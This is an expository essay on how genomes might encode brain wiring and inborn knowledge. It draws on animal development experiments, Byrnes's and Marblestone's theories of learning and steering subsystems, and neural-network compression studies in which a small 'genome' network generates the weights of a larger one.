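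Mitchell and Cheney argue that DNA directly specifies only how strongly molecules bind to one another, and that together these bindings make some paths of development more likely than others. This would explain why most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits. It also fits the evidence that, in the right surroundings, a cell's surface molecules make it likely to connect to particular cells, but do not by themselves specify those connections.

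The autoencoder analogy explains less well how information gets into the genome. An autoencoder is trained by comparing its output with the original image and adjusting every weight to reduce the difference, whereas natural selection never compares an animal with a target. Mitchell and Cheney list how evolution assigns credit to individual changes as an open question. Unlike an autoencoder, an embryo also has to build its own decoder as it grows.

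### Circuits for courtship and circuits for memory

A generative model could produce an animal that knows a great deal at birth or one that has to learn nearly everything. The fly's brain contains some circuits with built-in knowledge and others that depend on learning.

Male and female flies behave differently in courtship and fighting, largely because of two genes for transcription factors, *fruitless* and *doublesex*. Their brains are mostly the same. Berg and colleagues found 7,205 cell types that look alike in both sexes, 114 that differ in form, 262 that only males have and 69 that only females have. The types that differ or occur in only one sex make up less than 5 per cent of the central brain in either sex. Many of them act as switches that send the same sensory information to circuits for opposite behaviours. Experience can modify these behaviours, but a fly does not have to learn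 whether to behave as a male or a female. By changing the wiring rules, a few regulatory genes give the fly something we could fairly call knowledge.

The mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, has a very different design. Its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, receive odour signals from about 130 other neurons, and the connections between the two groups are largely random. Even the number of Kenyon cells varies, from 1,917 on one side of the second female's brain to about 2,590 on each side of the first. The genome cannot have given each cell a meaning in advance if it fixes neither the cell's inputs nor the number of cells. The rule sets up a large collection of arbitrary odour detectors, and the fly learns which of them signal food or danger.

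Both circuits develop from rules for cell types, so we could find such rules in a human brain and still not know how much of it resembles either circuit. In mammals, adult wiring is also a poor guide to the rules, because experience has changed so much of it. Barabási and Barabási suggest that the rules may be visible in mammals only if researchers measure connections and gene activity together while the brain develops.

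## What animals know at birth and how inborn circuits direct later learning

Mammals, like flies, have some circuits that produce a particular behaviour without learning and others that become useful only through learning. To tell them apart, experimenters raise animals without the relevant experience, or with the wrong experience, and see what still develops.

### Burrows, shadows and maps

The oldfield mouse digs a burrow with a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that rises towards the surface but stops short of it. Its close relative the deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow with no escape tunnel. According to the review *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, all mice of this genus dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, so the two species differ more in what they build than in how they move.

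In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) gave oldfield mouse pups to deer mouse parents and deer mouse pups to oldfield parents. The pups still dug the burrows of their own species. Oldfield mice started digging at 17 days of age, ten days before deer mice, and by day 19 some were digging miniature versions of the adult burrow. They were not ahead in other behaviours, so they had not simply matured faster. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* reports that mice bred in laboratories for several generations also dig like their wild relatives.

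The genetic difference looks small. Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, crossed the two species and then crossed the hybrids back to deer mice. In the offspring, a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel no longer always occurred together. At least three regions of the genome affected the length of the entrance, while a single region was linked to the escape tunnel. That region may only affect when a mouse stops digging, with the rest of the skill coming from genes that both species share, so it need not contain a description of an escape tunnel.

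Laboratory mice run for shelter or freeze when a dark disc expands on a screen above their cage, sometimes within a quarter of a second, according to the review *The neural circuits of innate fear*. This leaves little time for processing, and several experiments implicate the superior colliculus, a visual area at the top of the brainstem, separate from the visual cortex. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found two groups of neurons there with separate pathways, one for escape and one for freezing.

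This reaction still depends partly on experience. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022) kept three-week-old mice in the dark for a week. Escape normally becomes more common with age, but in these mice it didn't, and they froze more often instead. After they were shown the expanding disc at four weeks, the effect was gone by five weeks. So mice don't need to learn that shadows are dangerous, but the circuit needs some use to develop normally.

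Zador uses place cells as his example of inheritance and learning working together. These neurons are in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and each fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In 2010 Rosamund Langston and colleagues recorded from rat pups about two and a half weeks old as they explored an open space outside the nest for the first time. The pups already had place cells, though they were less precise than those of adults. Neurons that signal which way the head is pointing were adult-like from the start, while grid cells, which fire at evenly spaced points across the floor, took longer to mature.

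The pups must have inherited a system ready to map any place, since they cannot have inherited a map of a place they had never visited. This system resembles the indigo bunting's way of finding north. The pups' system has a general fact about the world built in, that places stay where they are, and the pup learns the rest.

### What cortex becomes when its inputs change

Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT tested how far a brain region's function depends on its inputs by sending signals from the eye to the auditory cortex. In newborn ferrets, they destroyed some of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye. They also blocked signals from the ears from reaching the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input. In the grown ferrets, many neurons in the auditory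 cortex each responded to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together, as in visual cortex, but the arrangement was less orderly.

In 2000 the group reported a test of whether ferrets could see with this tissue. They rewired only the left side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light in the left half of their view, which the normal right side processes. When the researchers showed the light in the right half, which the rewired side had to process, the ferrets treated it as a light. They stopped doing so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

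The genome doesn't need separate designs for visual and auditory cortex, since the same tissue can do either job fairly well. The untidy map is consistent with some inborn difference between the two areas. Signals from the eye also carry inherited structure, because the retina sends them in an orderly layout and generates waves of activity before the eyes open.

Experiments on faces have produced conflicting results. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any. In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2008, Yoichi Sugita described infant monkeys raised for 6 to 24 months by caretakers in masks. When the monkeys first saw photographs of faces, they looked at the faces more than at pictures of objects, and could tell individual humans and individual monkeys apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they were good at telling apart only faces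 of that species.

Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues at Harvard reported the opposite preference in 2017. Monkeys normally develop face patches, small regions of cortex that respond much more strongly to faces than to other things. The team raised three monkeys without letting them see faces and scanned their brains. These monkeys had no face patches, but they did have regions that responded to hands, and the general layout of their visual cortex was normal. They also didn't prefer to look at faces, whereas normally raised monkeys did so even before their face patches appeared.

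The looking preferences conflict with Sugita's findings, but the missing patches don't, because Sugita tested behaviour and did not scan brains. With so few animals and different tests, neither result settles whether monkeys inherit an attraction to faces. The evidence that face patches need experience is stronger, but the genome may still influence where they form. In a 2020 study, people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces with their hands, and an area in roughly the usual place for faces responded. Because these people had never seen a face, the area's long-range connections may make it suitable for processing faces, whichever sense supplies the information.

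People born deaf or blind also show that general intelligence depends little on any one sense. Deaf children without other disabilities score close to the average for hearing children on intelligence tests that don't rely on speech, and blind people do about as well as sighted people on verbal tests. Deaf children whose parents sign to them learn sign language at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds to spoken sentences, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes errors in reading Braille.

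This is good evidence for an inherited ability to learn from whatever data are available, but weaker evidence about how much data people need, since a blind child can still learn about shapes by touch and distance by sound. Deaf children who have no access to speech or sign in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language, so some experience is necessary, though its form can vary.

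### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes accounts for both kinds of evidence by assigning them to different parts of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026, he defines a region as learning from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. He compares such a region to an artificial network with random starting weights, or to an empty flash drive. In the next post, *Two subsystems*, he calls the regions that learn this way the learning subsystem and the rest the steering subsystem.

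| Part of the brain | Share of human brain volume | What the genome supplies, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum, including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala | About 80% | Learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings |
| Cerebellum | About 10% | The same |
| Mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem | Under 10% | Detectors, reactions and reward signals |

Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. His earlier estimate was 96 per cent, but he then excluded the thalamus and the pallidum, a region deep in the brain, because they also do other things. The share is larger in animals with more flexible behaviour. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 51 per cent of a chicken's, 79 per cent of a chimpanzee's and 87 per cent of a human's.

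A cortex can learn from scratch without being a blank slate, and the learning rules it inherits can be complex. A cortex with a different learning rule in each of 50,000 patches would still fit the definition, though Byrnes thinks the real cortex is much more uniform. A convolutional neural network also fits, because its weights are useless before training.

A circuit can also meet the definition without learning about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. The bird could find the right movements by trial and error. We would call the song inborn even though the circuits that produce it would have learned from scratch.

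He argues that if the cortex starts out useless, everything useful that a newborn does must come from elsewhere. He cites a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the human cortex doesn't control the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gradually gains control during the first year and beyond. Swedish researchers found supporting evidence in the 1970s when they removed the cortex from kittens, which still grew up able to walk, eat and groom themselves.

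Cells that combine random inputs provide another argument for learning. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain, and each combines a few incoming signals. Suppose each takes four inputs from the ten nearest. Specifying one of the 210 possible combinations takes 7.7 bits, so listing the choices for all the cells would take about 3.9 × 10¹¹ bits, or 64 human genomes. A regular wiring pattern wouldn't need such a list, so this doesn't prove that the choices are random. But granule cells appear to play the same role as the fly's Kenyon cells, whose inputs are largely random. If theirs are random too, the cells that receive their output have to learn how to use each one's signals.

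Surveys of gene activity offer a more independent test. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types there. The learning regions (the cortex, striatum and cerebellum) have huge numbers of neurons but comparatively few types, which recur with modest variations from place to place. The steering regions (the hypothalamus and brainstem) have far fewer neurons of far more types. The number of types grows quickly with the number of neurons in the steering regions, while in the learning regions additional neurons are more of the same types.

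This matters for the genome because wiring rules specify connections between cell types. Suppose four fifths of the 5,000 types in the earlier table of connections were in steering regions, which make up less than a tenth of the brain. Then 96 per cent of the table's entries would involve at least one of those types. The cortex could therefore be very large even if its wiring rules took up little of the genome.

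Chen and Macosko interpret the pattern as support for the theory of Byrnes, who inspired the idea and helped them while they were writing. The counts come from large surveys that were not designed to test his theory. However, the brain could have many types of neuron without having many rewards. Swallowing, for example, uses dozens of muscles in a strict order, timed to avoid breathing in food, and hundreds of such routines could account for much of the variety of neurons.

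Some evidence on looming shadows appears to conflict with Byrnes's hypothesis that the parts of the amygdala that learn from scratch cannot organise an unlearned reaction. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015) traced a path from the superior colliculus through the thalamus to the amygdala, and found that damage to the amygdala blocked all the defensive reactions. Byrnes could reply that the path ends in another part of the amygdala, or that the brainstem organises the reaction and needs the amygdala only as a trigger. The lesions don't rule out either reply, but they show that the boundary between the two subsystems is less clear than the table suggests.

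### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued for decades that infants start with core knowledge, a few inborn systems for thinking about things like objects, places, numbers and other people. The system for objects includes the principle that objects move along continuous paths and still exist when out of sight. On this view, infants don't have to discover that the world contains objects, so they learn about particular ones quickly.

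In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped there, as if they had expected the hidden box to block it. Byrnes would ask whether they had already learned this, since even a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. This objection is weaker against a 2009 study of newborns a few days old. After hearing sequences of 4 or 12 sounds, the newborns looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects.

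Chicks provide a stricter test, because experimenters can control everything they see from hatching. In 2024 Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues reported raising chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped from one hiding place to another while out of view. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones. When tested, they still searched for a hidden object where they had seen it disappear. A learner with no initial expectations about objects should have learned that they jump, so the chicks must have had a strong prior before hatching.

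Byrnes lists other opponents of his view, including the psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think the mind has many inborn specialised parts. He also warns that infant research can mislead. Newborns stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music as well as at an adult sticking out a tongue, yet two respected books report as fact that they are copying the adult.

Core knowledge and learning from scratch don't completely contradict each other. Byrnes allows for any amount of inborn circuitry in the midbrain, so a chick's expectations about hidden objects could come from there. But Spelke thinks that children build on core systems when they later learn about number and geometry, and people do most of that thinking with the cortex. If the cortex begins with no useful representation of objects, it must learn one from experience, guided by the regions beneath it.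 The disagreement is therefore over whether the cortex itself starts with concepts, and experiments that only measure where infants look cannot settle this.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected more directly, pointing out that neurons in the visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. This part of the cortex therefore seems useful before any visual learning. Byrnes allows that learning can begin in the womb and that retinal waves may supply false sensory data for it. This is plausible, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any useful wiring found at birth could have resulted from earlier activity.

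### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome has no direct way to attach fear or pleasure to anything the cortex represents. An adult's cortex has neurons that represent spiders, but they are different neurons in each person, so the genome cannot specify them in advance. Byrnes argues that this is why the brain has two visual systems. The superior colliculus has its detectors in the same place in everyone, so evolution can wire them directly to a reaction. The visual cortex can learn to recognise things for which no inborn detector could have evolved, such as one particular tree.

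In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the example of spiders to explain how the first system could teach the second. Marblestone gave Patel a similar account. The steps are as follows.

1. A detector in the brainstem responds to something small, dark and high in contrast that moves quickly towards the body. It is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and may miss a spider that sits still.
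2. The detector triggers a flinch and a signal that something bad has happened. It also turns the eyes and attention towards the spider.
3. Elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala, a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch. They receive signals from many neurons in the cortex, and whenever a flinch occurs, connections from neurons that were active just beforehand get stronger.
4. The cortex has meanwhile learned a concept of spiders from all kinds of experience. The neurons for this concept are active when a spider appears, so they become good predictors of the flinch.
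5. The same neurons are active when someone says "There's a spider on your back." The predictor responds, and its output can set off the brainstem's reaction, although the detector has seen nothing.

Ordinary error correction is enough for the third step. Count a flinch as 1 and no flinch as 0, and let the predictor add up the strengths of its active connections. After each event, every active connection changes by:

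learning rate × (actual flinch − predicted flinch)

If a spider neuron is active before each flinch and the learning rate is 0.5, its connection grows from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A neuron that is active equally often with and without a flinch gains no lasting advantage.

If someone is daydreaming about a pop star when a spider runs past, the neurons for the pop star are active just before the flinch, so the predictor could wrongly link the two. Byrnes proposes that attention prevents this. In his account, the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, which clears the daydream from the cortex, and the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. This would also keep the fear from fading when someone thinks about spiders without seeing one.

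The genome needs to specify only the detector, the reaction and the line that carries the reaction to the predictor. The cortex supplies everything about words, webs and basements. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the same approach to imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to its mother. In Marblestone's example, a man feels ashamed because he imagines that a famous scientist has heard him misdescribe his work. Evolution could not have built in knowledge of the scientist or of podcasts, but it could provide crude signs of status and disapproval and let a predictor find the rest.

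Byrnes says he is very confident about the detectors and predictors but less sure of his specific accounts of social instincts. It is uncertain whether people have an inborn spider detector. In a study described in Discover's *Scaring Babies for Science*, 16 six-month-olds reacted more to pictures of spiders and snakes than to pictures of similar-looking flowers and fish. But heightened interest isn't necessarily fear, and BrainFacts' *Becoming Afraid* reports that children who fear spiders typically start to do so at about age six or seven. Neither result tests the detector Byrnes describes, which responds to skittering movement that the pictures didn't show. His mechanism could be correct even if spiders are a poor example of it.

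### Many loss functions, switched on in sequence

A loss function is the score that training lowers, such as how badly a language model predicted the next word. Engineers usually pick a single simple one. In December 2025, Marblestone described to Patel a hunch that evolution may have built much of its complexity into the loss functions, with different ones for different areas of the brain, "turned on at different stages of development". Because selection has favored successful animals over many generations, he suggested, evolution could encode a curriculum for what each area should learn and when.

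If he is right, the genome passes on a good deal of knowledge, but as goals and warning signs instead of finished skills. It would then be misleading to say that animals inherit "mainly the ability to learn", because two animals with the same learning rules but different loss functions would end up knowing very different things. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, Marblestone suggests that squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other largely because their steering subsystems reward different things.

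A 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman shows how such a curriculum could work. It starts with an inborn detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the model learns what hands look like. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn where a person is looking, provided that it can already find faces. A child who can follow a gaze can learn from what adults attend to. The genome would have to supply only the first detectors, and each stage of learning would provide the teaching signal for the next.

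There is good evidence that brains have more than one teaching signal. Flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and each kind sends signals to its own part of the mushroom body. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to or further from the tutor's song. This feedback is strong when the bird practises alone and weak when it sings to a mate. A brain can therefore strengthen or weaken a teaching signal depending on the circumstances, but these findings don't show that the signals follow a fixed sequence over development.

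To test whether the teaching signals form a curriculum, researchers would need to map which signals reach each area of the mammalian cortex and at what ages. They could then block one signal during its supposed stage. If Marblestone is right, the animal should fail to acquire one skill but learn others normally. If it learned nearly everything on time, the signal was not an important part of a curriculum. In Asterisk, he also proposes comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. His theory predicts that these circuits will differ clearly, while the cortex will differ mostly in size. It would be evidence against his theory if the important differences were in the cortex's starting connections.

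Evan Balaban and colleagues transplanted pieces of the developing brain from quail embryos into chicken embryos. Some chickens with quail tissue in the midbrain later crowed in the rhythm of a quail. In a 2001 study, chicks with certain quail grafts preferred the calls of a mother quail to those of a hen. Transplanting a small piece of tissue had transferred an inborn preference for a sound from one species to another. Such a preference determines which animal a chick follows and therefore what it learns, but the experiments did not test whether the chicks' later learning changed.

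## Experiments that squeeze a trained network through a small genome

Nobody can yet read an animal's wiring rules from its DNA, so biology gives only indirect evidence of how much skill a small genome can pass on. Researchers can test this directly in artificial networks by making a small set of numbers generate all the weights of a larger network, then measuring what that network can do before it has learned anything.

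### How one network generates another

Shuvaev and colleagues used two networks. The p-network (for phenotype, the finished organism) performs the task, and the much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's weights. Their simplest task was recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The p-network had 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 picture, 800 hidden neurons, and ten output neurons, one for each digit. It had 636,010 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

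Every neuron has a label of ten binary digits. The g-network takes in the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair sets all the weights in the p-network. Each digit stands for a surface molecule that the neuron either carries or lacks, so the g-network acts as a set of rules about which molecules attract each other. The researchers did not intend the g-network as a realistic model of development.

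Each pixel's label has five digits for the row and five for the column. Both numbers are written in Gray code, a form of binary in which each number differs from the next by a single digit. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so two pixels side by side could have very different labels. In Gray code, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. Shuvaev and colleagues explain in their 2021 draft of the paper that Gray code helps the g-network find rules that depend on position.

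The two networks trained in turn:

1. The p-network trained briefly on the task, in this case on 10,000 pictures.
2. The g-network trained to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. The g-network generated a complete set of weights, which replaced the p-network's own.

The researchers repeated these steps 500 times. A small g-network cannot copy the trained weights exactly, so each round loses some detail. The p-network then starts its next round of training from weights that the g-network can produce. Over many rounds, this favours p-networks that both perform well and compress well. For the final test, the researchers generated a p-network and showed it new pictures without further training.

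They express their goal as a single quantity to minimise:

J = E₀ + γH

E₀ is the p-network's error before training. H is the complexity of the genome, which the researchers measured by counting the adjustable numbers in the g-network, and γ sets how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller genome. In practice, they chose a size for the g-network and then reduced the error as far as they could. J has no term for how quickly the p-network learns afterwards.

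A g-network can stay small even if the p-network is very large. Labeling N neurons takes log₂ N binary digits per label, so doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label. In one version, the g-network that generated the weights between the pixels and the hidden neurons had 951 adjustable numbers. A g-network of the same shape for the 10¹⁰ neurons of the human cortex would need 34-digit labels and about 2,400 adjustable numbers. It would not have to store the labels, because the neurons could be numbered in sequence.

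But this calculation shows only that 2,400 numbers can assign some weight to every pair of neurons, not that the weights would be useful. Harder tasks may need a larger g-network, and an embryo would also need instructions for putting the right molecules on each cell.

### Skill before training

With random starting weights, the digit network got 10 per cent of answers right, the rate expected from guessing, and reached 98 per cent after about 20 epochs (passes through the training pictures). A g-network with 1,973 numbers generated a p-network that got 94 per cent right with no training.

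The team also tried CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. The p-network had nine convolutional layers, and each layer had its own g-networks. At first this failed, because untrained g-networks produced p-networks that could not learn. The team fixed this by mixing the p-network's own trained weights with the generated ones. The share of trained weights fell from nearly all at the start to 37 per cent after 20 rounds and under 1 per cent after 100.

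The other tasks involved action. BeamRider is a video game in which the player shoots down enemy ships, and HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged animal that has to run forwards. The table shows the results. The last two g-network sizes were calculated from the compression.

| Task | Numbers in the p-network | Numbers in the g-network | Compression | Before training | Fully trained, uncompressed |
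|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 920 | 3,571-fold | Close to full score | Full score |
| HalfCheetah | 6,092 | about 1,240 | 4.9-fold | Close to full score | Full score |

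The BeamRider result is less impressive than its compression suggests, because training only doubled the score in that game. In HalfCheetah, networks that started from random weights usually made the simulated animal move in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or flipping over and gliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. The compressed networks learned only conventional running.

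The team shuffled the generated weights of a digit-recognition network to check that each weight's position mattered. The network's score fell to chance, so its skill depended on which neurons the weights connected. But the shuffled network then learned much faster than usual. The overall mix of large and small weights therefore helped learning even without specific wiring, and a genome could describe such a mix in very few numbers.

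These results are evidence that a small genome has room for more than a way of learning. At four bytes per number, the largest g-network in the table takes up about 60 kilobytes. The part of the human genome that concerns the brain is about 14 megabytes by the middle estimate, enough to hold more than 200 networks of that size, although real inborn skills may need far more information than sorting small photographs does.

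### A head start without faster learning

The compressed networks did not learn faster on CIFAR-10, although Shuvaev and colleagues had expected them to. A compressed network that started at 76 per cent accuracy improved from there at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76 per cent by training. The learning curves matched when the researchers shifted them sideways to line up the scores. Compression had only let the network skip the early part of training.

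The experiment only partly tests the claim that evolution passes on mainly the ability to learn. It could not have produced an inherited learning rule, because the g-network encoded only starting weights and every network was trained with the same ordinary method. Good starting weights might still have sped up learning, but here they did not. The experiment therefore shows that a small genome can pass on a skill, and that inheriting a skill need not speed up further learning of it.

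It does not show that small genomes are bad at passing on a readiness to learn, because the researchers selected only for low error before training. They justified this choice with a simple model of survival, in which the chance of living through each step is:

1 − α(1 − c)

Here c is the share of correct answers and α is how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94 per cent of the time has a 0.6 per cent risk of dying at each step, while one that guesses among ten options has a 9 per cent risk. Within several dozen generations of the simulation, animals with inborn skill replaced those that had to learn everything. But the researchers assume that the same skill stays useful, and they acknowledge that their model does not explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

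Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's article about the study suggests that we may "learn quickly because the genome's limits force us to adapt". The study's CIFAR-10 learning curves don't support this, but some of its tests on new tasks provide limited support.

### Learning something new

The researchers hoped that compression would keep general features and drop incidental ones, so that compressed networks would adapt easily to related tasks. The digit network showed some sign of this. Neurons in the compressed version resembled edge detectors, while those in the uncompressed version picked out patterns that looked more like individual digits.

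However, the first test of adaptation failed. Shuvaev and colleagues used the g-network for digits to set the starting weights of a p-network, then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The p-network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random starting weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. The team suspected that both tasks were too easy to require general knowledge of images.

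CIFAR-10 gave better results. The new task used SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. A network with random weights took about 20 epochs to learn it, while one that started with all the weights trained on CIFAR-10 needed only one. A network that started with weights from the g-network did equally well, although this meant transferring 92 times fewer numbers.

When the researchers carried over only the first layer and started the others at random, the compressed version learned faster than a direct copy of the trained layer. It reached 50 per cent correct in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Carrying over only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. This is probably because early layers detect simple features common to most pictures, while the last layers sort pictures into the categories of one task.

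The benefit was larger in HalfCheetah. When the team increased gravity by 50 per cent, the compressed network did badly at first but improved within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed network, which had also trained under normal gravity, learned much more slowly. It had to unlearn tumbling and gliding, which no longer worked well, before it could learn to run.

So an inherited skill can make a related one easier to learn, even if it doesn't speed up further learning of the original skill. This help comes from inherited knowledge about images or movement. It fits Zador's description of inborn circuits as a scaffolding for learning better than it fits the idea that the genome contains a learning algorithm and hardly any knowledge.

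### Learned weights that pass into the genome

The most serious biological objection is that the algorithm is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. In these experiments the p-network learns, and the g-network then trains to copy the result, so each generation inherits a compressed version of what the last one learned. Animals have no known way of writing learned changes in their synapses back into their DNA.

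*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, describes the genome's contents as "a compressed representation of life experience accumulated across generations". The phrase describes the algorithm well but misleads about biology. The digit p-network passed on the values of more than 100,000 trained weights in each round, while natural selection works only from how many offspring each organism has.

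Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this feature is unrealistic and say they used it for efficiency. They defend it by citing the Baldwin effect, in which learning during life changes which inherited traits selection favours. If animals that learn a behaviour quickly leave more offspring, selection may gradually make the behaviour inborn, as though learning had passed into the genome. The algorithm copies the learned weights directly instead of simulating this process, on the assumption that selection would eventually reach a similar result.

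The experiment produced 1,973 numbers that generate a good digit recogniser, and those numbers would work equally well if natural selection had found them. This shows that compact genomes for such skills exist, but not that mutation and selection could find them, or how long that would take.

A rough calculation suggests that evolution could have enough time to accumulate the information in the 1,973 numbers. At 8 bits each, they contain about 16,000 bits. Selection could add that much in about 54,000 generations at Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, or in as few as 26 at the limit of 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated for humans. But these rates only limit how fast information can accumulate. Selection also needs a series of small changes that each improve survival, and we don't know whether such a series exists here.

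Other methods avoid copying learned weights. When Barabási and Beynon tested inborn skill, they never let their networks learn before changing the genome. After each batch of pictures, they calculated how to change every number in the genome to reduce the error, then discarded the network and generated a new one. Although this is not Lamarckian inheritance, it gives the genome far more information than natural selection does, because real mutations are not aimed at reducing an error. Lachi and colleagues trained their genomes in a similar way.

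### How far the compression goes

The highest ratio in the table is less than a hundredth of Koulakov's 400,000-fold figure for the human cortex, and the tasks are far simpler than what a foal does when it stands up and follows its mother.

But the ratio is a poor measure of how difficult the compression was, since it depends on how many unnecessary weights the larger network had. BeamRider's ratio is about 700 times HalfCheetah's, yet the two g-networks are of similar size. Engineers can often delete 90 per cent of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so part of any large ratio comes from removing weights that hardly mattered. Part of the ratio between a brain and its genome may likewise come from connections that hardly matter.

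The number of genome bits a skill needs is more informative. These experiments give that number only for simple skills, and some of the counts are incomplete. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, the researchers built convolution into the p-network, so the 14,958 numbers in the genome did not have to encode it, although it is among the most useful things a visual system could inherit.

### Other small genomes for large networks

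Researchers were generating weights from compact descriptions before the work at Cold Spring Harbor. HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci published in 2009, places neurons at points in space. A small network takes the coordinates of two neurons and outputs the weight between them, which makes symmetrical or repeating patterns easy to produce. HyperNEAT improves this small network by mutation and selection, so it avoids the Lamarckian objection.

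In *Convolution by Evolution*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2016) combined the two approaches. They evolved the structure of the small network but trained its weights and passed the learned weights to its offspring, which they described as Lamarckian. About 200 numbers were enough to generate the 157,684 weights of a network that reconstructed images. The generated network was fully connected, but its weights came to approximate convolution. So convolution can arise from a compact genome without an engineer having to build it in.

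In the same year, David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le introduced hypernetworks, in which a small network generates the weights of a larger one and ordinary training adjusts both together. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that hypernetworks, in their present form, have to store at least one number for each neuron. The human cortex has 10¹⁰ neurons, so even one bit per neuron would exceed the genome's 6 billion bits. The genome doesn't store the labels that Shuvaev and colleagues use, so their method avoids this limit.

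In their 2019 work on weight-agnostic networks, Adam Gaier and Ha searched for wiring diagrams that work when every connection has the same arbitrary strength. Some of these networks could recognise digits far better than chance, so wiring alone can contain part of a skill.

Barabási and Beynon used a genome closer to biology, made of molecular labels like those in the equation that Kovács and colleagues applied to the worm. The basic version saves little space because every neuron needs its own list of molecules. A digit-recognition network with a single layer of weights reached its full accuracy of 93 per cent only when the genome was 90 per cent as large as the list of weights.

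Adding space made a great difference. In a second version, each molecule is most common at one point on a grid of neurons and becomes rarer with distance, like the chemical gradients that guide axons. Three numbers describe each molecule on each layer, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. With a genome of roughly 160 numbers, a 4,000-fold compression, this version got more than 80 per cent of digits right before any learning. That is about four times the compression Shuvaev and colleagues achieved at a similar score.

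However, Barabási and Beynon also tried an encoding with no biological design, which mixes fixed random patterns in adjustable proportions. On the larger digit network, it did about as well with the same number of adjustable values. Much of the extreme compression on MNIST is therefore possible because digits are easy to recognise, and it is little evidence that brains use any particular encoding.

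In the model of Lachi and colleagues, the genome gives only a range of connection strengths for each pair of cell types. The model is based on an earlier one called the probabilistic skeleton, which used neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. Its designers improved the earlier model with an evolutionary method, whereas Lachi and colleagues adapted it so that they could use ordinary training. They also tested their version on a simulated four-legged robot. Among 100 networks drawn from one genome, skill on rough ground had almost no correlation with skill on stairs (0.065). In this model, individuals therefore inherit a range of possible skills, and those with the same genome can be good at different things.

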